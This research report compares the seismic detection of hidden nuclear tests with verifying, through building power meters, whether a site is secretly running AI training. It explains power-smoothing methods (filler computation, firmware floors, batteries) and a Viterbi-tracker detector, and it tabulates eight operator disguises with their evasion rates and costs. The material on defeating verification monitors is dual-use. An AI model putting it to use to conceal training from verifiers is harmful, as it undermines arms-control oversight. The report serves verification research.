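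When Pakistan tested on 30 May 1998, surface waves from an earthquake in Afghanistan about half an hour earlier happened to obscure those from the explosion. Analysts could not measure Ms for the test, though Pakistan had announced it anyway. Large earthquakes also hamper newer methods. Kitov searches for weak events by comparing recordings with those of earlier events from nearly the same place, and he notes that this works badly during the aftershocks of the biggest earthquakes, because the background then resembles the signal. The tester's main problem would still be timing the explosion to follow a large earthquake.

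A more ambitious proposal was to set off several explosions in sequence so that their combined waves would resemble an earthquake's. It is the only one of the four proposals aimed mainly at the type of signal. It dates from around 1970, when analysts relied largely on mb:Ms, so a tester had to get only two measurements right. Digital instruments now record a broad range of periods, and the National Research Council judged that the imitation no longer works. Verifiers overcame it by measuring more of the signal, without any change to the rules on testing.

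### Explosions among mining blasts

Each day, mining companies in the United States set off about 30 blasts of more than 50 tons, and some blasts worldwide exceed 10,000 tons. These blasts produce much weaker seismic signals than their size suggests, although in the early 1990s seismologists worried that they would overwhelm a monitoring system. To break the rock into small pieces, miners split the charge into many units, typically of less than 100 kg each, and fire them one after another, which is called ripple firing. A study of blasts in the former Soviet Union found that this usually weakened the signal by a factor of 30 to 100 compared with a single explosion of the same total size.

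*Identifying Seismic Events* explains that ripple firing also makes a blast look somewhat like a small earthquake, because both spread their energy over a large area. A nuclear explosion releases its energy all at once, so if it took place during a mining blast, its P wave would rise above those of the separate charges unless its yield were very small. Researchers have tested this by adding recordings of single explosions to recordings of mining blasts and trying to tell them apart. A 1993 study of this kind concluded that a hidden explosion could be at most a tenth the size of the blast around it.

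The size of test this allows depends on how one measures the blast. The largest routine mining events in the IDC's reviewed list for 2007 and 2008 had magnitudes of about 3.9 to 4.0. The council equates 3.9 with a well-coupled nuclear explosion of 200 to 600 tons, and a tenth of that is 20 to 60 tons. Elsewhere it gives the limit as a few hundred tons, apparently counting the explosive the miners load instead of the signal it produces. Either figure is well below a kiloton. A tester who wanted a larger yield would also have to build a cavity and bear all the costs of decoupling.

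A mine provides a reason for digging and for seismic signals, but only six regions stood out in the reviewed list for routine blasts above magnitude 3.5. They accounted for 508 of its 41,728 shallow events over those two years. Analysts have so many recordings from each of these regions that an unusual blast would be easier to spot there than almost anywhere else. A surface blast also sends low-frequency sound through the air, which a deeply buried explosion does not, so the treaty's sound sensors help analysts judge how much of the energy was released underground.

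Two alleged Soviet examples of testing under cover of mining are poor ones, since stations recorded both explosions. A 2.1-kiloton explosion on the Kola Peninsula in 1972 reached magnitude 4.6 at 47 stations, so it was well coupled. An explosion of about 0.3 kilotons in a Ukrainian coal mine in 1979 produced a signal about a third as strong as it would have in hard rock, which the council attributes to the softness of the surrounding rock.

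The medium around an explosion can also strengthen its seismic signal. When the Russian submarine *Kursk* sank in August 2000, the larger of two explosions, equivalent to roughly five tons of TNT, produced a local magnitude of 3.5 because water transmits an explosion's energy to the seabed efficiently. By the council's formula for stable rock, a contained underground explosion would need about 100 tons to reach the same magnitude, though the two magnitude scales are not identical. Bowers and Selby describe how analysts recognised the source from a regular ripple in the spectrum, caused by a gas bubble expanding and contracting in the water.

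### When the discriminants fail and nobody is cheating

Deliberate evasion matters less if the discriminants already misclassify tests that nobody tried to hide. North Korea announced each of its tests, yet Selby notes that the first three had a higher Ms than other explosions of similar mb. On a plot of recent events in Eurasia, the 2006 test was at the edge of the earthquakes, while Chinese and Indian tests were clearly separate from them. Two studies found that the P/S ratio at high frequency did identify the 2006 test as an explosion. Simple P waves and a strong short-period Rayleigh wave at a nearby Chinese station also helped to some extent, because they pointed to a shallow source.

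Pakistan's test of 28 May 1998 produced more unusual waves. Its P waves were complex at most distant stations, and it sent out strong Love waves, probably from strain released in the surrounding rock. Its mb of 4.9 and Ms of about 3.4 placed it between the historical explosions and the earthquakes of the region, where deep earthquakes also plot. But three stations, in Australia, Antarctica and the United States, recorded simple P waves that did not fit an earthquake at a depth of 5 km or more. This implied a shallow source, and for a shallow source those magnitudes suggested an explosion. Each piece of evidence was weak, but together they made a reasonably strong case.

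*Isolating Source Information in mb and Ms with Model-Based Corrections*, by Anderson, Patton and colleagues (2010), tries to build such surprises into the test itself. Its starting assumption is that every event is an explosion until the waves show otherwise. The method predicts the Ms that a contained explosion of the observed size would produce, including the effect of rock that the shock pulls apart above the explosion, and examines the difference between prediction and measurement. It also gives the average over n stations a standard error of

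$$SE = \sqrt{\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

where σ is the noise at a single station and τ is the error that comes from not knowing the depth, the rock or the way the source moved. Suppose σ is 0.3 magnitude unit and τ is 0.2. With one station the error is 0.36, with nine it is 0.22, and with a hundred it is still 0.20. An analyst who left out τ would put the last figure at 0.03 and be far too confident. More stations do not cure ignorance of the source, which is likely to be greatest at a site where nobody has tested before. In 2010 the group was still checking the method against past events.

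Rayleigh waves from an explosion of about mb 4.5 are so weak that a verifier needs stations at regional distances to detect them. Stevens and Day's models suggest that explosions and earthquakes may become harder to tell apart below that size, but researchers who studied Nevada found that the two groups move further apart there.

### Small events at short range

For events far smaller than that, the P/S ratio is the most promising discriminant. *Seismic discrimination of controlled explosions and earthquakes near Mount St. Helens* tests it in Washington State on 23 borehole explosions, of local magnitude 0.9 to 2.3, and 406 earthquakes, of 1.0 to 3.3. The researchers had up to 95 seismographs, most less than 120 km from the source. Using the median ratio of at least 16 stations, they identified at least 98 per cent of the explosions and mistook at most 6.3 per cent of the earthquakes for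 explosions. The results were worse with four stations or fewer. Frequencies of 10 to 18 Hz worked best, because the explosions' S waves weakened relative to their P waves as the frequency rose.

These are good results for events that a distant network would often miss entirely. But they come from one volcanic region and from chemical explosions whose timing and position the researchers controlled, with no tester trying to mislead them. Bowers and Selby count roughly 60,000 earthquakes a year of mb 3 or more, so a false-alarm rate of 6.3 per cent would produce about 3,800 false alarms a year worldwide, which would be hard to manage. The treaty's network is also much sparser than the one in this study. When complete, it should have at least three primary stations within about 2,200 km of any point on the continents.

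In February 2026, US officials alleged that China had secretly carried out a nuclear explosion at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it, which China denied (NDTV). The evidence was a magnitude 2.75 signal at a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles (720 km) away, according to *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026). The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, confirmed that its network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but the organisation's head said that it was "not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence" from these data alone. The smallest explosion that the network can identify is about 500 tonnes, and both events were far below that (CTBTO, 2026).

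The magnitude 2.75 event could have been a small explosion, a larger one muffled by a cavity, or an earthquake. If it was a well-coupled explosion, the council's formulas give a yield of about 20 to 50 tons, depending on the region's geology. Lop Nor has no thick salt, so a cavity there would have to be in hard rock. If the cavity muffled the explosion by a factor of 10 to 20, as the council would expect a cautious tester to assume, the yield could be 200 to 1,000 tons. The US official who gave the magnitude saw very little possibility of an earthquake, but CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test that day and considered the public satellite and seismic evidence inconclusive.

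Kitov reprocessed three days of the network's recordings for the region around the site, using his method of comparing signals with those from earlier events, which can lower the detection threshold by about a factor of ten. He found 30 events, while the IDC's reviewed list had one, an mb 3.9 event more than an hour after the disputed signal. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 6:00 and 15:00, which suggests mining and other industry. No analyst had checked these automatic detections, and they do not establish what caused the events. The method also needs an earlier event from nearly the same place, so it could miss a test at a new site.

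A larger event near the same test site was much easier to classify. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) examines an mb 4.8 disturbance whose waves in central Asia resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests.

### Evidence other than seismic waves

Seismologists cannot tell a single underground chemical explosion from a nuclear one of the same size, even with a perfect seismic discriminant. Telling them apart takes radioactive evidence. The treaty provides for 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive particles, some of which also sample for gases such as xenon, and for inspectors who could visit a suspected site. Radioactive gas has leaked from many past tests in hard rock, and instruments can now detect much smaller concentrations than they could a decade before the council's report. But inspections can begin only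 when the treaty enters into force, which still requires nine ratifications. Until then, there is no agreed procedure for settling a case like the one at Lop Nor.

Recent research looks at yields that seismologists have little hope of identifying. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) focuses on explosions equivalent to between one gram and 100 kg of TNT, and notes that specialists often cite one ton as the yield below which the treaty's network detects nothing. *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (2026) considers detecting the burst of neutrinos from a fission explosion, which pass through rock almost unhindered. A detector close to a declared chemical explosion might show that no nuclear reaction had taken place, but this would require the host state's cooperation, which a secret tester would not offer.

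The treaty bans all of these explosions, but the seismic signature is hardly an obstacle to testing the smallest ones. A tester can also weaken the waves of a larger explosion by setting it off in a cavity. As the yield grows, though, the cavity becomes more expensive, the test harder to keep secret and a leak more likely, and the largest reduction on record comes from a test of less than half a kiloton. Making an underground explosion look like an earthquake has proved harder, and no published scheme has done so reliably once the waves are strong enough to read at several frequencies and stations.

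## Why does training make a data centre's power rise and fall, and how cheaply is that flattened?

During training, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then wait for one another, so the data centre's electricity use rises and falls with them. This pattern is easier to change than the seismic signature of a nuclear test, which a country can alter only by changing the ground around the device. Data-centre engineers first noticed the effect in 2023, when the first very large training clusters came online, and many of the published measurements come from people who were trying to get rid of it.

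### From one chip to a whole building

During the forward and backward passes, a GPU draws close to its rated power, which is 700 W for Nvidia's H100, a common training chip. While the chips exchange gradients, most of their arithmetic circuits are unused, and the draw can fall close to the idle level of about 100 W. It jumps back up when the next iteration starts. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, attributes the swing to synchronous training, in which the GPUs go through these phases together. Their rises and falls therefore add up, whereas those of the thousands of unrelated jobs in an ordinary data centre happen at different times and largely cancel out.

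*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) works out how large the sum can be. An H100 that drops from 700 W to 100 W sheds 600 W. Its power supply passes on only about 90 per cent of what it takes from the grid, so the swing on the grid side is

$$\Delta p = \frac{700 - 100}{0.90} \approx 667 \text{ W}$$

per chip. With 100,000 chips in step, that makes 66.7 MW.

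Other estimates of the fall in power are smaller. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes an H100's power falling by 80 per cent almost instantly, so a run on 50,000 chips would drop from 35 MW to 7 MW. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models an average fall of 30 per cent, with computing taking up 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle. Ko and Zhu chose these values from other people's reported measurements because nobody had published data from the newest data centres. For a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the three estimates compare as follows.

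| Source | Fall during the exchange | Swing |
|---|---|---|
| *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* | 86 per cent (to idle) | 66.7 MW, with supply losses |
| Jensen and colleagues | 80 per cent | 56 MW, chips only |
| Ko and Zhu | 30 per cent on average | 21 MW, chips only |

Part of the spread probably comes from how engineers write the training software. If the chips send some gradients while they are still computing others, they idle less and their power dips less, though Choukse and colleagues note that most runs keep a significant synchronisation step. Other equipment also makes the swing smaller as a share of the server's power. GPUs account for a little more than half of the power that engineers provision for a server, so if everything else in it drew steady power, an 80 per cent fall at the chips would be 40 per cent or somewhat more at the server.

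The iteration rate varies even more than the depth. Ko and Zhu use 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second (Hz), while *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* assumes iterations of one to ten seconds. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) gives a range of 0.05 to 1 Hz, with faster ripples of 5 to 30 Hz during the high-power phase. A verifier therefore has to search for iterations across an about thirtyfold range of frequencies, from 0.05 to 1.5 Hz.

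A regular on-off pattern is not a pure tone. It consists of one tone at the cadence and others at multiples of it. If the chips spend a share d of each cycle computing, the amplitude of the main tone is

$$a = \frac{2\,\Delta p}{\pi}\,\sin(\pi d)$$

With d at 0.8 and a swing of 667 W, this gives about 249 W per chip, or 24.9 MW for 100,000 chips. The total would be 42 MW if computing took up half of the cycle. A detector that tracks the cadence looks for this tone, so its signal depends on the ratio of computing to waiting as well as the depth of the fall in power.

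Power also swings over longer periods. Operators regularly save a copy of the model and its training state, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work. The chips do little arithmetic while they hand over the data. Uptime Intelligence's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) describes power dropping steeply at checkpoints and shooting back up tens of seconds later. In the trace that Choukse and colleagues published from a large H100 run, the deepest dips come about 22 seconds apart. Faults can cause even sharper drops. On a 40 MW cluster, a fault made the load fall at up to 193.7 MW a second, fast enough to take the whole cluster from full power to zero in about a fifth of a second.

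Ko and Zhu also model fine-tuning, in which engineers train a finished model further on a smaller set of data. In its early stage, power rises and falls more slowly, at 0.3 to 0.7 Hz, and drops further, by about 80 per cent. In its late stage, power stays high and hardly fluctuates, which they attribute to a lower learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each update. If an agreement's definition of training includes fine-tuning, some of the training it covers may show little fluctuation to detect, even when the operator hides nothing.

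### Inference on the same meter

Uptime Intelligence states that inference does not create electrical patterns similar to those of training. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of energy storage, contrasts the sub-second jumps of training with the smoother demand of inference. Inference servers are not synchronised, so one may be starting a reply while another is finishing one.

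These are mostly judgements by engineers concerned with the grid, and some of their assumptions would not suit a verifier. Ko and Zhu leave inference out of their model because they expect it to be small, intermittent and housed on separate low-power equipment. But Meta's engineers say that their 150 MW cluster, described below, can run either training or inference. An operator could therefore declare such a site for inference and still have all the equipment that training needs.

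Average power is a poor guide to whether a server is training a model, because training draws a wide range of power and meaningless arithmetic can draw just as much. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements of a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. The server drew 1.86 kW when idle and a median of 7.92 kW while training a language model. Training an image classifier drew 4.68 kW with small batches and 6.26 kW with batches eight times as large. A stress test that multiplied matrices to no purpose drew 7.97 kW.

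Their recordings could not show the cadence because they took one reading a minute, and a large run might complete sixty iterations in that time. A meter needs more than two readings per cycle to show the cycle. *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) has since provided traces of training and inference from one American supercomputer, at five or ten readings a second, which is fast enough to show a cadence of 1 Hz. The researchers measured jobs on varying numbers of servers and simulated the profiles of whole facilities. Their data help with the lack of inference data that Kimpson and colleagues faced, but they are not a recording of a large inference site.

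### Why the grid needs a steady load

Supply and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment, but generators respond slowly. A modern 200 MW gas turbine may be able to change its output by only 0.5 MW a second. Repeated power swings are a separate danger because grids and generators have natural frequencies at which small pushes build up into large oscillations. Choukse and colleagues put these frequencies below 1 Hz for long transmission lines, from 1 to 2.5 Hz for neighbouring generators, and from about 7 Hz upwards for turbine shafts. In January 2019 an unstable generating unit in Florida set off an oscillation that stopped only when operators took the unit out of service. The source was about 200 MW, and the synchronised part of a large training run may exceed that.

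Grid operators have responded by limiting how fast large loads can change their power draw. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compares nine operators and reports that the limit is 10 MW a minute in Alberta and 60 MW a minute in Denmark. A 66.7 MW swing, which training produces in a fraction of a second, would have to take nearly seven minutes under Alberta's limit.

Utilities may also cap the strength of regular fluctuations within a band of frequencies, for which Choukse and colleagues give 0.1 to 20 Hz as an example. Most of the energy in their own trace lies between 0.2 and 3 Hz, so a utility that enforces such a cap is asking the operator to remove the same fluctuations a verifier would look for.

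Engineers call the remedies power smoothing and apply them in the computation, in the chip's firmware, in the rack and at the edge of the site.

### Filler computation

One way to stop a chip's power from falling is to give it other work. Firefly, a program built by Choukse and colleagues, monitors each GPU's activity and starts matrix multiplications whenever that activity drops. It can hold a chip at up to 100 per cent of its rated power, and in their tests it slowed the real work by less than 5 per cent. But Firefly has to process readings every millisecond, which ties up many ordinary processors, and a fault in the filler work can crash the training run because the two share the chip so closely.

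Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, report a simpler version at a much larger scale. Meta's cluster has 83,000 GB200 accelerators, a later Nvidia generation than the H100, in five buildings that together draw 150 MW. Meta's engineers considered a filler that switches on at each drop, but it would have needed substantial changes to their core AI software, and their power readings arrived too slowly to trigger it, so they chose one that runs all the time. It uses only numbers already inside the processor, so it takes no memory from the training, and it yields when it detects competition for the circuits.

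Running alone, the filler draws nearly 800 W per accelerator, about four-fifths of Meta's 1,020 W limit. Across all 83,000 accelerators, it could sustain a load of about 66 MW. Ardestani and colleagues report an effect on the application of less than 3 per cent and write that the training pulses are "completely mitigated".

That is the strongest published evidence that an operator can flatten a very large run with software alone, but it is a graph from the operator itself. The engineers wanted to protect electrical equipment, and a fluctuation of a few hundred kilowatts on such a site would hardly matter for that purpose. They do not report how much of the tone at the cadence remained, and a detector that adds up many cycles could find a tone too faint to see in a graph.

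The filler changes neither the batches nor the updates, so the model should need no extra training tokens to reach the same loss. It does increase the time needed to process those tokens, and a 3 per cent slowdown adds about three days to a 100-day run. It also uses electricity. On Ko and Zhu's figures, filling a 30 per cent drop that lasts for 20 to 45 per cent of each cycle would raise energy use by about 6 to 16 per cent.

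### A floor in the firmware

The GB200 also has its own smoothing function, which either the developer or the cloud company can set. The settings are how fast the chip's power may rise and fall, a floor below which it may not drop while work is in progress, and how long it stays at that floor after work stops. When power would fall below the floor, the chip uses extra power to stay at it. Hardware counters control the function, so it reacts faster than monitoring software.

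Choukse and colleagues simulated this function on their recorded training trace with the floor at 90 per cent of rated power, the highest setting available, and energy use rose by 10.5 per cent. Short peaks can still reach 110 per cent, so the chips' power can vary by at least 20 per cent of its rated level. On a 100 MW job that is 20 MW, twice what a utility with a 10 MW limit would allow. Frequent use also wears the function out, and a counter on the chip tracks how much of its life remains.

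The firmware floor would be less of a problem for a verifier than Meta's filler, because it leaves some of the power swing in place. But Choukse and colleagues suggest adding a filler like Firefly where the firmware falls short.

### Capacitors and batteries in the rack

Energy storage flattens the load without deliberately wasting power. A capacitor or battery charges while the chips exchange gradients and discharges while they compute, so the grid supplies close to the average power.

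Nvidia builds capacitors into the power supplies of the GB300, the successor to the GB200. According to Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, they hold 65 joules per GPU and cut peak demand on the grid by 30 per cent in a training test. Sixty-five joules would cover a 1,000 W drop for only 65 milliseconds, so the system also caps the chips' power at the start of a run and burns power after it ends.

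Longer gaps need batteries. Jensen and colleagues, at Stanford, built a prototype called EasyRider and explain its electronics in a companion paper, *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026). It sits between the rack and the rest of the building, senses changes in the rack's current and opposes them from a battery, with no software involved. How much of a fluctuation at frequency f gets through to the grid is at most

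$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (2\pi f/\omega_L)^2}}$$

where ω_L is a setting that limits how fast the grid-side power can change. The prototype sets it at 0.1 per second, which holds changes to no more than a tenth of the rack's rated power each second. Measurements on a test load stayed within that limit.

By the formula, part of a training signature survives the flattening. A 100 MW cluster with the prototype's setting could still change its load by several megawatts a second, far faster than Alberta allows. If Alberta's limit applies to every change in load and the chips' power drops by 80 per cent, a cluster of that size would need a setting of about 0.002.

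| Time between dips | Share that gets through, prototype setting | Share that gets through, Alberta's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.6 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
| 10 seconds | 16 per cent | 0.3 per cent |
| 22 seconds | 33 per cent | 0.7 per cent |

Under the prototype's setting, with one iteration per second, the 24.9 MW tone in the 100,000-chip example would shrink to 0.4 MW. Deep dips 22 seconds apart would keep a third of their strength, so a verifier might do better to look for the dips than for the iterations. Under the stricter setting, neither would be easy to see.

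Alberta's stricter setting needs more storage. The battery must hold at least the size of the power drop divided by ω_L, which for an 80 MW drop is 0.22 megawatt-hours at the prototype's setting and about 10.7 at Alberta's. The prototype has a 7.4 kilowatt-hour battery for a 10 kW load, far more than its test required. Ten thousand copies would hold 74 megawatt-hours, enough for either setting.

Parts for the 10 kW prototype cost about $3,500, including some spent on trial and error. A 100 MW cluster would need 10,000 such units, or about $35 million in parts. Jensen and colleagues put the price of a GB200 rack at $3.7 million and the cost of smoothing its power at less than 1.25 per cent of that. Their figures imply about 130 kW per rack, so 100 MW would supply some 760 racks, worth about $2.8 billion. Song and colleagues list construction costs of $11 million to $12 million per megawatt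 in Virginia, which adds more than $1.1 billion for the building. The parts therefore come to a little under 1 per cent of the combined cost of the racks and building. This estimate leaves out installation, and the group has built the system only at 10 kW, but mass production and smaller batteries should lower the price of parts.

Filler costs less than batteries up front but more to run. If it raised a 100 MW cluster's energy use by 10.5 per cent, as Choukse and colleagues simulated for the firmware, the extra electricity would cost about $9 million a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Losing 3 per cent of the work of $2.8 billion of racks that last five years would cost another $17 million a year. Batteries would pay for themselves in under two years if they lasted that long, and Jensen and colleagues ran a model of battery ageing that gave lifetimes of about ten to sixty years, depending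 on the training trace. Filler would be cheaper for concealing a single run of a few months, and it needs no new equipment.

### Storage for the whole site

A large battery can also be installed where the site connects to the grid. Mohammadi and colleagues class these batteries as slow, suited to changes over minutes or hours, while storage in the rack responds in milliseconds to seconds. Jensen and colleagues say site batteries smooth only slow changes. They call the batteries expensive, without giving a price, and add that the operator must buy enough capacity for the expected peak at the outset and that a single failure would expose the grid to the whole swing. Choukse and colleagues see site batteries as a supplement to rack-level measures in very large deployments.

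A site battery can also provide backup power and reduce peak demand. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) notes that these uses compete with smoothing for the same limited capacity, and proposes reducing the need for storage by choosing when waiting jobs start. If two jobs have similar cycles and one starts half a cycle later, its peaks fill the other's troughs. This works at a site with several training jobs but does little for a single run that fills the cluster.

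### What a flat load proves

An operator with a smooth power curve can easily explain it, and the explanation may well be true. Grid rules may require smoothing, Nvidia sells equipment for it, and engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta have published their reasons for wanting it. Smoothing is therefore not proof that the operator means to hide anything. A verifier who found a large cavity dug secretly in a salt dome would have better grounds for suspicion, because the secret digging would at least need explaining.

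One objection is that a site running only inference has much less to smooth. If inference lacks large synchronised power swings, an operator who declares only inference but runs filler on every chip is using electricity to fix a problem the site doesn't have. That would be a fair reason to ask questions, but not much more, because the smoothing equipment may have come with the racks, or the operator may want to keep the option of lawful training later. Limits on how fast a load may change also apply to inference sites when they start up or shut down.

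A better reply is to put a second meter between the storage and the chips, because storage hides the swing only from instruments on its grid side. The second meter records the load as the chips create it. Jensen and colleagues criticise site batteries for leaving the swings in the building's internal wiring, and Nvidia designs its racks to tolerate the fluctuations that remain inside them.

The number of meters a verifier needs depends on where the storage is. Meta's cluster has about 60 main switchboards and, at 36 accelerators per rack, some 2,300 racks. With a site battery, the swings would still be visible at every switchboard, so a few dozen meters would cover the whole cluster. If the storage were in the racks, the verifier would have to measure inside them. A random sample of racks might be enough, since power rises and falls together in all the racks of a synchronous run, provided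 that the operator can't learn in advance which racks the verifier has chosen.

The meters already in place would not be enough for a verifier, who would need independent meters that take at least several readings a second. Meta's rack power supplies report an average over one second, logged every few seconds. A power swing that repeats once a second (1 Hz) averages out over that interval, so it would not appear in these records even with no smoothing. The records also come from the operator's own equipment.

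Even good meters in the right place fail against filler and, to a large extent, against the firmware floor. Both act on the chip itself, so no point on the cable carries the original swing in power. The parties could agree that operators must smooth with storage, at a cost of perhaps $35 million in parts per 100 MW, and may not run filler on sites they declare for inference. But a power meter couldn't verify the ban on filler, which Meta's engineers can turn on with a single software setting.

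## Can a changed training schedule hide from a power meter on the building?

Even without smoothing equipment, an operator could disguise training by changing its schedule, that is, how long each iteration lasts and how much work it contains. Kimpson and colleagues built a detector for a meter on a building's power supply, tested eight types of disguise against it and estimated what some of them cost. They simulated the power data because companies that run large facilities keep their measurements private.

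### The test and the simulated site

The verifier has five minutes of readings to decide whether the site is running its declared inference (the null hypothesis) or one large training run instead (the alternative). In both cases, the main job has 90 per cent of the peak computing power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The verifier sets a threshold that gives a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

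The simulation uses Ko and Zhu's model of training, which had the smallest drop in power of the three compared in the previous section. If the larger estimates are right, training would be easier to detect than in the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift in the cadence. In practice, an overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow a whole run by tens of per cent for tens of seconds to hours.

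The researchers had to write their own model of inference. It combines broadband fluctuation from decoding, a slow swell, and short pulses for prompt processing, on average one every 12.5 seconds. The swell represents models that send each token to a few specialised parts and so do uneven amounts of work. The researchers deliberately made the simulated inference noisy. It varies more than training does within the frequencies that the detector searches, but has no preferred frequency.

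The simulation also treated the site as a single serving system. A real building would hold many independent ones, whose fluctuations partly cancel. With 100 of them, the load would be 100 times larger but its fluctuations only about ten times larger, so a real inference site may well have a steadier load, relative to its size, than the simulated one.

Measuring one chip would have been a poor substitute. On a single A100, an older Nvidia GPU, the researchers found that the cadence changed the chip's power draw of about 370 W by only a few watts, because it had no other chips to wait for.

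### Why a wandering cadence escapes a simple test

A spectrum shows how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency. If a training run has a steady cadence of 0.9 Hz, its spectrum has a narrow peak, called a line, at 0.9 Hz. The simplest detector compares the highest peak in the range of likely cadences with the typical level.

The researchers' version of this test averages the spectra of 51-second stretches, which can separate frequencies about 0.02 Hz apart. If the cadence varies by 0.1 Hz during the recording, the line's power spreads over several neighbouring frequencies, lowering its peak. The test detected 98 per cent of training windows when the cadence was steady, 59 per cent when it varied by 0.1 Hz and 23 per cent when it varied by 0.4 Hz.

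Another standard method, the harmonic F-test, tests for a wave with a constant period throughout the five minutes. It never detected more than 3 per cent of training windows, even with no drift, because the length of each iteration also varies randomly by about 10 per cent.

### How the tracker follows the cadence

Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a detector from fields where a wandering frequency is normal, such as passive sonar, which detects vessels by the sounds they make, and the search for gravitational waves. The detector is called a Viterbi tracker, named after its search algorithm. Suvorova, Sun and colleagues (2016) tested the method on simulated signals from a star whose rotation speed wanders, in *Hidden Markov model tracking of continuous gravitational waves from a neutron star*.

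The tracker first cuts the recording into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half, and calculates a spectrum for each frame. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies one-sixteenth of a hertz apart, which gives 23 frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. The resulting spectrogram shows how strongly the power varies at each frequency over time.

The next step turns the spectrogram into a contrast map. For each bin k in frame j, the tracker compares the strength S with the median strength of that frame:

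$$L_{kj} = \ln\frac{S_{kj}}{\tilde S_j}$$

A bin at the median strength scores 0, and one ten times as strong scores 2.3. Because each frame has its own median, a general rise in the site's power does not register as a line in the tracker.

It then searches for the best path through the map, choosing one bin in each frame. The path earns the contrast of every bin it visits and pays 1 for each bin it moves up or down between frames. Its score is the average over the N frames:

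$$V = \frac{1}{N}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_{k_j j} - \sum_{j=2}^{N} |k_j - k_{j-1}|\right]$$

Suppose the cadence rises by one bin and the bin it left falls back to the median. If the line has ten times the median strength, a path that follows it gains 2.3 points in the next frame and loses 1 for changing bins, so the move raises its score immediately. If the line has only twice the median strength, the path gains 0.69 points per frame, so the line has to stay in the new bin for two frames before the move raises the score. The tracker can therefore follow a strong line that drifts slowly. Random noise also has bright spots, but they are scattered, and a path loses points for jumping between them.

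There are about 10^49 possible paths. To avoid listing them all, the Viterbi algorithm keeps only the best path to each of the 23 bins in a frame, then extends those 23 paths into the next frame. The whole search takes fewer than 19,000 comparisons.

Even a recording of pure noise has a best path, so a score is meaningful only when compared with scores from an honest site. The researchers scored simulated inference sites and set the threshold at about 0.91, which 1 per cent of them exceeded. In the paper's example of declared inference, the best path scored 0.73. A verifier at a real site could not rely on simulated scores and would need either recordings known to contain no large training run or artificial comparison traces generated from the recording being tested.

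### Results without a disguise, and the meter required

When the operator hid nothing, the tracker detected every training window at drifts of up to 0.4 Hz, 99 per cent at 0.8 Hz and 96 per cent at 1.5 Hz. This was at most 4 percentage points below an approximately optimal test, which detected every window. That test uses the exact average spectrum of both kinds of site, which no real verifier would know.

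The rates come from only 200 simulated windows of each kind, so the 1 per cent false-alarm rate is approximate. Two false alarms in 200 are compatible with a true rate from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second for the tracker to work reliably. At that rate or faster, the tracker detected nearly every window. At one reading a second it detected 33 per cent of them, and at one every two seconds it did no better than chance.

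A meter that takes two readings a second can only measure cycles of up to 1 Hz correctly, so a cadence of 1.3 Hz appears as a false one at 0.7 Hz. The tracker finds the false cadence equally well, because the simulated meter doesn't filter out fast variation before each reading. A meter with a sharp filter for this would need about 3.4 readings a second.

Each reading must also average over no more than half a second. If a cycle at frequency f passes through a meter that averages over τ seconds, the share of its amplitude that survives is

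$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f \tau)}{\pi f \tau}\right|$$

Averaging power readings over half a second preserves 64 per cent of the amplitude of a 1 Hz oscillation. Averaging over one second removes the oscillation entirely, and it cut the tracker's detection rate to 32 per cent even at 20 readings a second. The power supplies in Meta's racks would fail both requirements.

A more basic limit is that the tracker searches only for cadences between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. Some of the sources in the previous section report iterations of up to ten or twenty seconds, or 0.1 to 0.05 Hz. An honest operator's large run could therefore have its main line below the searched range, although multiples of the cadence might still fall inside it. The verifier could search lower frequencies, but would need longer frames.

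### Eight types of disguise

In the study's threat model, the operator knows how the detector works, including its threshold, but cannot tamper with the meter. Each disguise changes only the main training run. Kimpson and colleagues tested a range of settings for each and measured how much four of them reduced throughput on an A100.

| Type | Disguise | Most windows hidden from the tracker | Throughput cost |
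|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Random pauses between iterations | 24 per cent | 159 per cent |
| Timing | Slow drift of the cadence | 3 per cent | 356 per cent at one setting |
| Timing | Varying the work per iteration | 55 per cent | about zero |
| Timing | Slipping the start of iterations | none | not measured |
| Frequency | Moving the cadence within the searched range | none | not measured |
| Waveform | Softening the rises and falls | none | not measured |
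| Waveform | Filling the dips | none | upper bounds only |
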